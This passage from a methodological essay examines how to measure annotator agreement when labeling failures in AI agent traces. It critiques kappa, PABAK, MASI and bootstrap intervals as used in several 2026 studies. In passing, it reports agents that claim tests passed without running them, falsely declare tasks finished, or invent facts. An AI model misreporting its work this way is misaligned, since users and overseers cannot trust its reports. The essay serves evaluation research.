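PABAK is 0.737, but Cohen's kappa is −0.005, and the experts disagreed about every link that either of them rejected. The highest PABAK of any pair was 0.976, for 415 labels. That pair rejected five labels between them, and they never both rejected the same one.

Four of the six kappas were negative, and all four involved the second expert, who accepted more than 99% of the items. The first and third experts agreed somewhat better, with kappas of 0.197 for labels and 0.233 for links, and the first rejected all three labels that the third rejected. The low average therefore comes largely from the second expert's leniency, which readers could not tell from the PABAK of 0.853 alone.

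A kappa near zero does not show that Ríos-García and colleagues' labels were bad. Many were easy to get right. For example, the rules required every tool response to count as evidence. If almost all the labels are correct, experts have few errors to agree on. Still, the low kappa means that this review provides almost no evidence that experts recognize the same errors.

The study also reports that the experts agreed with the model (95.7%) more than with one another (92.6%). An expert agreed with the model by accepting its label. If two experts each reject 4% of the labels and never the same ones, each agrees with the model 96% of the time, and they agree with each other 92% of the time. Experts who rarely reject the same labels would always agree with the model more than with one another, so this result does not show that the model labels as well as an expert.

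This review is also hard to use as support for one of the study's main findings, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. The researchers count evidence as ignored when the model drew no link from it to a later judgment or hypothesis. The prompt told the model to leave out a link when it was uncertain, which would make agents seem to ignore more evidence than they did. The experts apparently judged only the links the model drew, so their agreement is little evidence of whether it missed any.

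### Five traces and seventy decisions

Small samples make all these coefficients less precise, and a set of failure labels often contains fewer independent observations than labels. If two annotators apply MAST's 14 categories to five traces, they make 70 pairs of yes-or-no decisions. A formula that treats these pairs as independent gives too narrow a confidence interval, because decisions about the same trace are related. An annotator who skims the middle of a trace can miss several failures there, and a different reading of what the user wanted can change three or four categories at once.

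A better method, called a cluster bootstrap, is to resample whole traces. The analyst draws five traces at random from the five labeled ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some traces can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then calculates kappa from all 70 decisions in the new sample, repeats both steps several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

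In an invented example, two annotators label five traces using 14 categories. In each of four traces, they agree completely, marking 3 categories present and 11 absent. In the fifth, they agree that one category is present and seven are absent, but each marks three that the other does not. They agree on 64 of the 70 decisions, and kappa is 0.76. If a new sample is drawn from these traces, its kappa depends only on how many times the fifth trace appears.

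| Times the difficult trace is drawn | Probability | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.03% | −0.05 |

The middle 95% of resampled values runs from 0.33 to 1.00. The usual formula, from McHugh, treats the 70 decisions as independent and gives 0.57 to 0.94. Resampling with 20 traces in the same proportions gives 0.53 to 0.94, so the usual formula's range for five traces is about as narrow as one should expect from 20.

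Even the wider interval is probably too optimistic. Five traces cannot represent all the ways a run can be difficult, and if the annotators had drawn only easy ones, every resample would have given a kappa of 1. Resampling traces also keeps the same annotators, so the interval does not show how well two other people would agree.

Larger studies have the same problem. Ríos-García and colleagues list 2,492 comparisons, but these come from 25 traces and fewer than 1,000 labels and links, most of which are counted once for each pair of experts. They give no interval for kappa. Anyone calculating one should resample the 25 traces.

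### What a paper should report

Readers can interpret a coefficient only if they know what the annotators saw before labeling. A paper should state whether the annotators began with an unlabeled trace, draft labels or a colleague's finished labels, whether they had already discussed the same traces, and whether they helped write the codebook. If they reviewed drafts, "acceptance rate" or "revision rate" would be a more accurate name for the result than "inter-annotator agreement".

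The paper should then state exactly which judgment the coefficient measures agreement on. For each category, it should give the same four counts as the table for the 433 links, so that readers can calculate percent agreement, kappa or PABAK themselves and see when a coefficient depends on eight cases. The number of traces and the way researchers chose them both matter more than the number of decisions. A set of clear examples, unlike a random sample, doesn't support claims about the whole collection.

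A good report can describe the labeling procedure and results in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "Two annotators who had not worked on the codebook labeled 60 randomly chosen failed runs without draft labels or discussion. For incomplete verification, both marked 14 runs, only the first marked 6, only the second marked 5, and neither marked 35. Cohen's kappa was 0.58, and resampling whole runs gave a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.78." If researchers also publish each annotator's labels from before any discussion, others can check the calculation and try a different statistic.

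## Labeling a trace that contains several failures

Failed runs usually contain several failures, so researchers have to tell annotators which ones to label. The rule they choose largely determines what annotators disagree about.

### One trace under three rules

Suppose a user asks an agent how much a company refunded to customers in March.

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes, without looking at the list of columns, that the orders table has a column called "refund" |
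| 2 | Queries that column and gets an error, because it does not exist |
| 3, 4 | Sends the same query twice more |
| 5 | Guesses that a column called "credit" holds the refunds, queries it and gets $41,200 |
| 6 | Reports $41,200 without checking what the column contains |

The credit column also includes gift vouchers, so the answer is too high. An annotator might label this trace as follows:

| Rule | Labels |
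|---|---|
| List every failure | Unsupported assumption (steps 1 and 5), invalid tool call (step 2), step repetition (steps 3 and 4), no verification (step 6) |
| Name the first failure from which the agent did not recover | Unsupported assumption (step 5) |
| Name one primary category | No verification |

Annotators who list every failure don't have to decide which one mattered, but their lists may not be equally complete. One annotator might list three failures, treating the assumption at step 1 and the query at step 2 as a single failure, counting the repetition once, and overlooking step 5 because that query worked. An annotator who counts every faulty step separately would list six.

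An annotator who names only the first failure from which the agent did not recover has to judge cause and effect. The agent gave up on the refund column at step 5, so it seems to have recovered from its assumption at step 1. But another annotator could argue that the real mistake was guessing at column names, and that the agent never recovered from it because it guessed again at step 5.

When annotators must choose one primary category for a trace, they disagree about which failure is most severe. The agent's guess at step 5 produced the wrong number, and the error remained because the agent didn't check it. An annotator who expects agents to guess wrong now and then would probably choose the missing check as the primary failure. A developer worried about the cost of tool calls might even choose the repeated calls.

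Choosing one label is even harder when the categories are similar. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for testing safety, three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the final labels for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm in 84.7% of runs each, but matched the label for how the agent failed in only 67.3%. These percentages don't measure how often the students agreed with each other. Two of them matched the final label for how the agent failed in 35 and 30 runs, so they could have agreed with each other in as few as 15 runs or as many as 45.

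### Naming one critical failure

*AgentRx* contains 170 failed runs, each labeled with one critical failure, which it defines as "the first unrecoverable failure by any agent in an execution trajectory". Its annotators first marked every failure, meaning any point where the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome. For each, they recorded the step, a short description and the reason. They then chose as critical the earliest failure in the causal chain "from which the agent does not recover".

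The definition and the procedure can point to different steps, because an agent may fail to recover when it still could. In the refund example, the agent could have looked up the credit column at step 6, so nothing before the final answer was strictly unrecoverable. An annotator who follows the definition literally would choose step 6, while one who follows the procedure would choose step 5.

The same problem affects the run whose Who&When label *AgentRx* disputes. *AgentRx* instead labels step 33, where an agent used a made-up file name to try to open a PDF it had already downloaded. *AgentRx* considers recovery impossible from then on. But the annotation records where the agent had saved the file, so the agent could presumably have opened it on the next attempt. It would be safer to say that the agent did not recover.

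An agent can also recover only partially from an error. *TRAJDEBUG*, which finds critical errors automatically, still treats a repaired error as a possible cause of the failure if the repair took more than half of the run. An error that wasted steps should count only if the waste plausibly kept the agent from avoiding a later mistake, so the method does not automatically choose the earliest candidate. In the refund example, the repeated queries would matter if the agent had run out of steps before it could check the column.

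Annotators often have several candidates left after ruling out the repaired errors. Of the 331 non-critical errors in *TRAJDEBUG*'s sample of 50 failed runs, 104 persisted to the end of the run, or about two per run besides the critical one. Another 22 were never repaired but had no effect. In one, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

Once annotators have chosen the critical step, *AgentRx* has them assign it exactly one of nine categories, using yes-or-no questions to tell the categories apart. For Invention of New Information, the annotator has to identify the invented claim and confirm that no earlier evidence supports it and that the agent relied on it. Step 5 of the refund example passes all three tests. The questions make it much easier to agree on the category, but they don't resolve disagreement about whether the critical step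 is step 1, 5, or 6.

Three annotators independently labeled 30 of the runs, and their pairwise kappas were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. (The stated mean is 0.89, but these figures average 0.90.) *AgentRx* cites these kappas as evidence that its categories are clear, so they probably measure agreement on the category. It does not separately report how often the annotators chose the same step, though one would expect a rule about recovery to cause disagreement there. The annotators later used their disagreements to refine the definitions. At 20 to 24 minutes per run, the reported total of 62.5 hours is only enough to read each of the 170 runs once, so most of the critical steps were probably each chosen by only one person.

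All three rules give the same label when a trace contains a single failure, so the choice of rule matters much more for some systems than for others. The 44 runs of Magentic-One contain 295 failures, or 6.7 per run, while the runs of two other systems average about 1.3. An agreement figure that combines short runs with one failure and long runs with many will therefore be higher than the figure for the long runs alone. *AgentRx* does not break down its agreement figure.

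Long lists of failures can also exaggerate how much went wrong. In one Magentic-One run, the annotators marked 22 failures. Nine were for the browsing agent not finding information for the required date, and at least seven were for the coordinating agent trying to solve the problem by email. A reader could reasonably describe most of the list as two long failures.

### All categories, one primary category and one location

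In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to apply all three kinds of rule to the same runs. The researchers wanted to know whether methods for repairing failed multi-agent runs correct the failure or just succeed by chance on another attempt, so they had to identify where in each run to intervene. They gave 200 web tasks to three systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) and kept the 536 runs that failed.

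They reduced MAST to four categories. The first is violation of a task constraint, and the second is inconsistency among the agent's plan, action and outcome. The third is conditions the agent left unresolved at run time, such as missing information or a failed operation. The fourth, repeated or stalled progress, merges MAST's *step repetition* and *unaware of termination conditions*, which MAST's model annotator often applied to the same ChatDev traces.

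Three annotators with software experience practiced on example runs and then independently labeled all 536 runs. For each run, they marked every category that applied, chose one as primary, and picked one failure point, the earliest recorded event at which an error could be acted on and was connected to the final failure. The event could be an agent's action, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer. As the primary category, the annotators chose the one that gave the best-supported guidance for a repair at the failure point. They were not supposed to choose it by severity or treat it as the root cause.

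| Judgment | Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) | Average agreement of two annotators | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 (0.535–0.612) | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| Primary category | 0.622 (0.545–0.692) | 89.9% | 85.6% |
| Constraint violation | 0.696 (0.617–0.769) | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 (0.306–0.440) | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 (0.671–0.764) | 86.2% | 79.3% |
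| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 0.688 (0.628–0.745) | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| Type of failure point | 0.811 (0.759–0.857) | 94.0% | 91.0% |

All three annotators chose exactly the same failure point in 73.9% of runs, and at least two chose the same one in 95.9%. This judgment has no kappa because each run has its own list of events. All three gave identical answers to every question in only 39.2% of runs.

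This is much higher agreement on location than in *LongRCA Bench*, where two annotators named the same step 40.3% of the time. The explicit rule probably helped, but the failures also seem to have come early. To test their replay software, Luan and colleagues reran each case three times from just before the final failure point, and the 1,608 replays reused 6,159 earlier events, or fewer than four per replay. It is easier to agree on the earliest error when so few events come before it.

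The published figures for the primary category are inconsistent. Agreement of 89.9% with a kappa of 0.622 implies chance agreement of about 73%, so the three annotators must each have chosen the same category roughly 84% of the time. In the final labels, no category is primary in more than 38% of runs. Given this difference, the initial choices could match the final ones at most 54% of the time. Yet the counts in the appendix show that 58% of the initial answers matched the final ones in full, including the primary category. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so the 0.622 should be used with caution until someone recalculates it from the released labels.

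### When does a retry count as repetition?

Repeated or stalled progress was by far the hardest category to agree on. To separate it from an unresolved runtime condition, Luan and colleagues apply it only if the agent does the same thing again, or something equivalent, when earlier steps in the trace have already shown that its plan will not work. An agent can therefore fail once, try again once for a good reason, retry with different inputs or new information, or genuinely improve its plan without getting this label. If a problem remains unresolved but the agent does not repeat itself, the annotator marks an unresolved runtime condition.

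In the refund example, the error at step 2 showed that the column did not exist, so steps 3 and 4 count as repetition. If the database had timed out instead, one retry would have been justified, and an annotator would need to check whether anything had changed before the next attempt.

The rule is sensible, but it is unclear whether the annotators had it when they labeled the traces. The researchers list it among the annotation rules, but in their analysis of the results they say the low agreement motivated it. If they wrote it after the labeling, nobody has measured agreement between annotators who use it. If the annotators had it from the beginning, it did not work very well.

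A fourth annotator read the traces and the initial labels and produced the final ones, with authority to overrule the other three. The published agreement figures imply that the initial annotators marked repeated or stalled progress about 21% of the time, but in the final labels it applies to 288 runs, or 54%. The rule doesn't seem to explain this increase, because it mainly excludes cases, although it may have added some by counting equivalent actions as repetition.

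It seems more likely that individual annotators had overlooked repetition and that the fourth accepted most of what anyone had found. In 79% of runs, the final set contains exactly the categories that at least one of the first three annotators had marked. Those three had chosen identical sets in 280 runs, so the fourth kept every proposed category in at least 143 of the other 256. This makes the lists more complete, but it also keeps the false alarms of whichever annotator marks most freely. The kappas measure agreement only on the initial labels. The final labels depend on one person's judgment and have no agreement figure.

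### Scoring sets that partly overlap

When annotators can mark several categories, a coefficient has to reflect partial agreement. Suppose one annotator marks a trace {A, B} and another marks it {A}. The simplest approach treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so they agree on A and disagree on B. If only identical sets count as agreement, they score 0.

Jaccard overlap is the number of categories that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If one annotator marks {A, B} and the other marks {A}, it is 1/2. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) describes MASI, a stricter measure developed for linguistic annotation. MASI multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other,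 and by 0 if they have nothing in common. For {A, B} and {A}, MASI is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the distance between them is 2/3.

MASI suits failure labels fairly well. If one annotator's set contains the other's, the two may differ only in how much they noticed, whereas {A, B} and {A, C} suggest different diagnoses, and MASI gives that pair a similarity score of only 1/9. But it scores {A, B} against {A} the same whichever annotator found more, so it can't show that one of them habitually misses failures.

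Kappa and alpha require more than one trace because they estimate chance agreement from how often annotators use each label. Suppose the two annotators label ten traces. They both choose {A} for four, {A, B} for two and {B} for two. For the remaining two, the first annotator chooses {A, B} and the second chooses {A}.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa for category A | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa for category B | 0.62 |
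| Cohen's kappa for exact sets | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha with Jaccard distance | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance | 0.74 |

The calculation of the last value starts with the average distance between the two annotators' sets. Eight of the distances are 0 and two are 2/3, so the average is 0.133. The expected distance is the average over all pairs of the 20 pooled sets (ten {A}, six {A, B} and four {B}), which is 0.505. Alpha is 1 − 0.133/0.505, or 0.74.

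All five values describe the same labels. The separate kappas are the most useful to someone revising a codebook, since they show that all the disagreement concerns B. Exact matching is appropriate if a later analysis uses combinations of categories, but it becomes stricter as the codebook grows. With 14 categories, a single difference turns 13 agreements into a complete disagreement. Researchers who use Jaccard or MASI have to say how they treat two empty sets, because the Jaccard formula then divides zero by zero. Passonneau thinks that how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for.

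### A coefficient for multi-label annotation

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) proposed a single coefficient for multi-label data, partly because the existing ones have serious defects. One extension of kappa, from 2004, assumes that each item has a single true label and that extra labels express doubt, so it gives lower scores when annotators use more labels. It averaged 0.04 in simulations with perfect agreement and common labels. MASI on its own can score too high because it does not correct for chance. It averaged 0.79 for simulated annotators who chose common labels at random. Another method ignores agreement that a label is absent, and a fourth compares every pair of categories and gives only one score for the whole collection.

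Menzner and Leidner start from the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which two annotators agree, including decisions that a category is absent. Call this A_o. If p is the share of yes labels for a category across all annotators, chance agreement for that category is p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over the categories gives A_e, and the coefficient has the same form as kappa:

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

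In the example with ten traces, the annotators agree on 90% of the decisions. Chance agreement is 0.68 for A and 0.50 for B, averaging 0.59, so the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 0.76.

Apart from a small correction for sample size, this statistic equals Krippendorff's alpha when the distance between two sets is the share of categories on which they differ. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that it is therefore not really new. More usefully, they show that it is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate categories, with weights of 2p(1 − p).

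These weights are largest for categories that apply about half the time. In the first section's example, the common category has a kappa of 0.70 and the rare one has a kappa of 0.29. Their combined coefficient is 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.50, because the common category gets more than four times the weight of the rare one. This is a drawback for failure labels, since developers may most need to find the rare failures.

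The weighting does have the advantage that a team can't raise the coefficient by adding irrelevant categories to its codebook, because categories that nobody uses get a weight of zero. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences and agreed on 91.4% of the decisions. The table compares their coefficient with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume different levels of chance agreement.

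| Categories counted | Proposed coefficient | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The 11 that someone used | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The AC1 of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because, with so few positive labels, it could not have been lower than 0.83 however the annotators had distributed them. Menzner and Leidner recommend settling on the list of categories and the method of correcting for chance before annotation, and reporting the lowest possible value along with the result for each category.

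The new coefficient is about 0.62 when applied to the four kappas that Luan and colleagues report. A reader who saw only this number would probably conclude that agreement was reasonable for all four, and would not learn that kappa was 0.374 for repeated or stalled progress.

### Failures that nobody listed

If all annotators miss a failure, all these statistics count the result as agreement. In Luan and colleagues' study, the fourth annotator added 123 category labels that none of the other three had assigned, and 86 of them were for repeated or stalled progress. Judging from the published figures, all three had left this category unmarked in roughly 320 runs. If the fourth annotator was right, the other three were wrong in about a quarter of those runs.

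*MASIF* measured missed failures more directly by having two people audit a model's labels. It covers only failures that did not by themselves decide a run's outcome. The audit used five traces from each of nine combinations of system and benchmark. Of these 45 traces, 35 came from the MAST collection, but the audit did not test MAST's own labels.

Both auditors accepted 64 of the 73 failures that the model had listed (88%), and they never both rejected the same one. They agreed much less when they had to find failures themselves. Of the 21 failures they found that the model had missed, only five (24%) were on both lists.

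This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both auditors missed. *MASIF* doesn't give their separate totals, but if they divided the findings evenly, each found 13. Five of one auditor's 13 were also on the other's list, so each found perhaps 38% of the failures. That would mean about 34 missed failures in all, including 13 that neither auditor found. The estimate is too high if some of the 21 findings were not real failures, and too low if some failures are hard for anyone to find, which seems likely for long traces.

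Noticing many of the missed failures required evidence from distant parts of a trace. In software tasks, agents reported that tests had passed when they hadn't run them, or continued as though they had changed code that they hadn't. To notice this, a reader has to compare the claim with what the agent executed much earlier. In other cases, an agent opened a date filter without setting the date, and the omission became visible only when the coordinating agent asked again.

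Some of the 16 failures found by only one auditor depended on how the auditors defined a failure. If a worker agent returns a partial answer, one person may call it an incomplete action while another thinks it normal for the coordinating agent to ask for the rest. The auditors also differed on whether to mark every recurrence of an error or only its source, as annotators could with the repeated queries in the refund example. *MASIF* proposes linking such recurrences to a single event and marking the step where it began. Two annotators could then agree that they had found the same failure even if one had marked it twice and the other once.

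## Do models agree with humans as well as humans agree with each other?

The two *MASIF* auditors found mostly different failures in the same traces. A model that found all of them would seem to raise many false alarms if scored against either auditor alone. A low kappa between a model and a person can therefore mean that either one labels badly.

To judge a model's agreement with people, researchers need a human baseline, the kappa between people who labeled the same traces with the same categories. Suppose a failure category is present in half of the traces, and each person labels a trace correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The kappa between two people is then (2*p* − 1)². A model that is always right would have a kappa of 2*p* − 1 with each person, the square root of the human kappa. If the human kappa is 0.40, even a perfect model would reach only 0.63, so a model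 at 0.60 would be excellent. If the human kappa is 0.90, a model at 0.60 would be much worse than the people.

The calculation also explains how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. It only has to make fewer mistakes than they do, or make the same mistakes as one of them.

### One model and two annotators

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on mathematics and science questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol label 2,857 wrong attempts with 17 error codes. To check the labels, two people separately labeled 60 traces. The researchers then removed 18 of these, for example because the agent's answer turned out to be right. Each pair of labelers can be compared on 714 yes-or-no decisions, one for each code on each of the 42 remaining traces.

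The two people, here called A and B, had a kappa of 0.472 with each other. The model's average kappa with them was 0.538, so it seems to have done slightly better than a person, but the average doesn't show a large difference between A and B. According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, A marked 91 errors, B marked 117 and the model marked 120.

| Pair | Errors that both marked | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
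|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57 | 86.8% | 0.47 |
| Model and A | 50 | 84.5% | 0.38 |
| Model and B | 88 | 91.5% | 0.69 |

A and B agreed with each other much less than the model agreed with B, but somewhat more than the model agreed with A. Whether the model is as good as a person therefore depends on which person it replaces.

A's lower total explains little of the disagreement. The model marked 120 errors and could have included all 91 of A's, but it included only 50. A must have read some of the codes differently from both B and the model. The codebook's definitions can overlap. *Premature commitment* means that an agent stops while something essential is unresolved, and *verification omission* means that it submits an answer without a necessary check. An agent that submits an unchecked answer could fit both. The codebook has a rule against giving one error several labels, but annotators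 still have to decide which label to keep.

B and the model may have understood the codes correctly, or they may have shared a misunderstanding. Two annotators are too few to tell, and a third might have agreed with A. The uncertainty is also large. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems, the 95% interval was 0.393 to 0.554 for the human kappa and 0.470 to 0.602 for the model's average. They fairly describe the two levels of agreement as comparable.

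### Why a majority is easier to match

Many studies compare the model with a majority vote of several people instead of with each person. This raises the model's score even if its labels stay the same. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a separate check where three people sorted single steps of a trace into six types, such as planning, reasoning and verification. For 60 steps, the annotators could not see the model's label.

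| Comparison | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, average of the pairs | 63.2% | 0.470 |
| Model and one person, average | 76.0% | 0.644 |
| Model and the majority | 90.9% | 0.868 |

The model's kappa rose from 0.644 to 0.868 only because the reference changed to the majority label. A majority vote removes one person's careless label when the other two outvote it. The comparison also left out five of the 60 steps because they had no majority, and these were presumably among the hardest. The model matched the majority on 50 of the other 55 steps. Counting the five as disagreements would lower its agreement to 83%.

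The same effect complicates a result from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave two agents different halves of a puzzle and had them solve it by exchanging messages. A model annotator then answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation: whether every claim came from information one of the agents had stated, whether either agent asked the other for a specific fact, whether the agents combined their information before deciding, and whether the receiving agent recomputed the answer before accepting it.

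Four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations without seeing the model's labels. They agreed least on the first question, about made-up facts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398. Yet the model's kappa with their majority was 0.707. Sun and colleagues attribute the low human agreement to different thresholds, since deciding how strictly to treat every small value in a long conversation is hard.

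In one example from Sun and colleagues, an agent looking at a street map listed walls at positions such as row 1, column 3. The map had no wall there but had one at row 3, column 1, because the agent had swapped rows and columns. Sun and colleagues count this as a made-up fact, since the listed walls did not exist. A more lenient annotator could call it a misreading of real information. If three experts take the strict view and one takes the lenient view, the majority label is strict, and the model has to match only that label.

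The 0.398 figure measures agreement between individual experts, while 0.707 measures the model's agreement with their majority vote, which removes much of their individual variation. A fairer baseline for the model is the score that another expert of the same quality would get against the majority.

The simple model from the start of this section gives a rough estimate. A human kappa of 0.398 corresponds to experts who are right about 82% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, a majority vote of four such experts is right about 91% of the time. A fifth expert would then have a kappa of (2 × 0.815 − 1) × (2 × 0.910 − 1) = 0.52 with the majority, compared with 0.40 between any two experts. The table applies this calculation to all four questions.

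| Judgment | Kappa among the experts | Expected kappa of one more expert with the majority | Model's kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim has a source | 0.398 | 0.52 | 0.707 |
| An agent asked for a fact | 0.650 | 0.76 | 0.668 |
| The agents combined their information | 0.694 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| The receiver recomputed the answer | 0.567 | 0.69 | 0.508 |

After allowing for the advantage of the majority, the model probably beat the experts only on made-up facts and fell short on the other three questions. Without that adjustment, comparing the second and last columns would suggest that it beat them on three of the four.

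These estimates assume that the experts are equally good, that their mistakes are independent and that each answer is yes half the time, none of which is exactly true. For example, the kappas of individual pairs ranged from 0.306 to 0.494 for made-up facts. If ties were left out instead of settled by a coin toss, the expected kappa for made-up facts would be 0.60, which is still below the model's.

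A direct comparison would need no such assumptions. Researchers could leave out each expert in turn, take the majority label of the other three, and compare both the missing expert and the model with it. This would remove the advantage of the majority, but not the mistakes that experts share. If three of the experts overlook the same invented value, the majority label will still be wrong.

### Different categories and a tuned prompt

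Researchers sometimes use one set of categories to compare the model with people and another to compare people with each other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) studied why agents failed on difficult tasks from a wide range of benchmarks. According to its appendix, two separate panels of three people labeled the same 182 failed runs with 18 categories, and the kappa between the panels was 0.66. (The main text gives the same kappa but describes two annotators, 200 runs and 12 categories.) Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model annotator, reached 0.51.

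The true gap is probably larger than 0.15, because the human figure covers all 18 categories, while the model used only the 12 for which the panels had a kappa of at least 0.5. Without the six categories on which people agreed least, the human kappa would presumably be higher than 0.66. One panel never used three of those six, which helps explain why they were removed.

Shi and colleagues also report a narrower comparison on six categories, where the model's average kappa was 0.61 and the panels' was 0.71. They chose these six because the model had scored at least 0.5 on each, so the selection favors the model. They consider the model as good as a human annotator on these categories, although it scored lower than the panels even with that advantage.

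The reference labels differ too, because a failure counted as present if either panel had marked it. This makes the reference more complete, but a person could score above 0.66 against it. If each panel marked a tenth of all possible failures, a kappa of 0.66 between them would imply a kappa of about 0.85 between one panel and the combined labels. Holding the model to 0.85 would be unfair, because each panel helped to create those labels. Comparing the model with each panel separately would be fairer than using either figure as the human benchmark.

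The researchers also revised the category definitions in the model's prompt over 14 rounds, using the same 182 runs each time. This fitted the prompt to the test runs, so kappa would probably be lower than 0.51 on new runs.

The revisions show how sensitive a model annotator can be to wording. One category, *agent timeout*, covers runs that ended because the agent reached its time or step limit. With the original short definition, kappa for this category was 0.48. A longer definition told the model to give timeouts priority over categories about the content of the answer, but the model then never chose the category, and kappa fell to 0.

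Shi and colleagues think wordy instructions about priorities confused the model, leading to a kappa of 0 on timeouts. The timeouts can hardly have been too subtle to recognize, since they usually leave an explicit error message in the log. Anyone who had tested only the longer prompt might have concluded that the model could not recognize them. A published kappa for a model annotator applies to a model with a particular prompt, and readers need both to reproduce it.

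Changing one definition could also affect another category. In a *false success claim*, an agent runs its own check, sees a positive result and wrongly declares the task finished. In an *unverified claim*, it declares the task finished without a real check. When the researchers narrowed the definition of *false success claim*, the model moved many cases from that category to *unverified claim*.

This may have happened partly because the model had to choose at most three categories per run, while people judged each category separately. When the researchers asked the model about each category separately, it did worse. They think having to choose made it commit to an answer.

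### Failures that leave no evidence

Model annotators can also do worse than people because they have access to less information. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* tested two model annotators on the same 50 traces of agents carrying out research projects. One received only the transcript and answered in a single call. The other was an agent that could open the project's code, logs and data files and rerun calculations.

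| Labeler | Kappa for the 45 failure patterns | Kappa for the four root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Model annotator with access to the files | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Three experts had reached a kappa of 0.85, so testing only the single call would have shown a much larger gap between models and people. The better annotator also had a stricter procedure, and a program rejected reports that cited too little evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the files alone.

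According to one report, removing half of a neural network's connections had reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. But the data file listed 1,191.4 for the smaller network, the same as for the original. Someone who had only the report could not see this contradiction.

Other failures leave nothing comparable to check. To label an agent as failing to question a premise it took from a source, for example, an annotator has to decide how much questioning would have been enough. The study reports lower agreement on such judgments about an agent's reasoning. It treats the whole group of patterns concerned with depth of thought as less certain but gives no separate agreement figures for the group.

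That omission matters for the study's main conclusion, that agents cannot check and revise their own work. In the most common pattern, present in 82.5% of the traces, the agent recognized a flaw in its own work but did not correct it. This pattern belongs to the less certain group, though it may be easier to judge than the others in that group because an annotator can quote the agent's admission and compare it with the final report. Separate agreement figures would show whether it is.

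The human baseline of 0.85 also calls for caution because it comes from the fifth round of labeling and revising the codebook, and the researchers seem to have used the same 50 traces throughout. By then, the experts would have discussed many of the answers. The gap between the model and a human annotator new to the traces may therefore be smaller than the gap between 0.75 and 0.85. However, the researchers used a language model as well as people to decide whether the model annotator's patterns matched the human ones, and lenient matching would raise the model's score.

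The tested labels may also differ from the published ones. If the reported accuracy, precision and recall cover all the decisions together, the annotator marked about 10 patterns per trace in the test. In the full collection of 800 traces, it marked 12,712, or about 16 per trace. The 50 test traces came from all eight combinations of model and software, so they should not have had unusually few failures. The annotator may have marked failures more readily in the full collection, in which case the kappa of 0.75 might not apply there.

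### Two scales for the same agreement

Human and model agreement can also be reported on different scales. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents discuss a question over multiple rounds. The failures include agreeing too early and abandoning a correct minority answer. Three people labeled each of 200 failed debates with all the categories that applied. An automatic process, with most steps run by the small model GPT-5.4-nano, summarized the errors and evidence in each debate and then assigned categories.

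For the six broad categories, the average Jaccard overlap between people was 0.82, and the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 against the final human labels. For the finer categories, the overlap was 0.73 and the F1 score was 0.84. At first sight, the automatic labels agreed with people much better than people agreed with each other.

But F1 gives a higher number than Jaccard overlap for the same two sets. If two people mark {A, B} and {A}, their Jaccard overlap is 1/2, while F1 is 2/3. In general, for one pair of sets with Jaccard overlap *J*,

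F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

This conversion turns the human figures of 0.82 and 0.73 into about 0.90 and 0.84, almost the same as the automatic labels' 0.91 and 0.84. The conversion is approximate because it uses an average over many debates. The automatic labels also had the advantage of being scored against a reference that people had already corrected through adjudication, so they probably did about as well as one person, or slightly worse.

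Neither scale corrects for chance, which matters because some of the categories are so common. Elsewhere in the study, the automatic labels for failed debates include a failure to recover from an error in 94%, a problem with reaching consensus in 93%, a coordination problem in 53%, misuse of evidence in 38% and a reasoning error in 35%. An annotator who marked the three most common categories for every debate, without reading anything, would have an F1 of about 0.78 on these five. The 0.91 is clearly better, but the useful range is much narrower than 0 to 1. A kappa for each category would show where the automatic labels add information.

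### A kappa of 0.77 and a score of 11%

Two results from 2025 seem to contradict each other about how close models were to replacing human annotators. MAST's model annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 with human labels, which suggests that models were close, but the best model in *TRAIL*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%.

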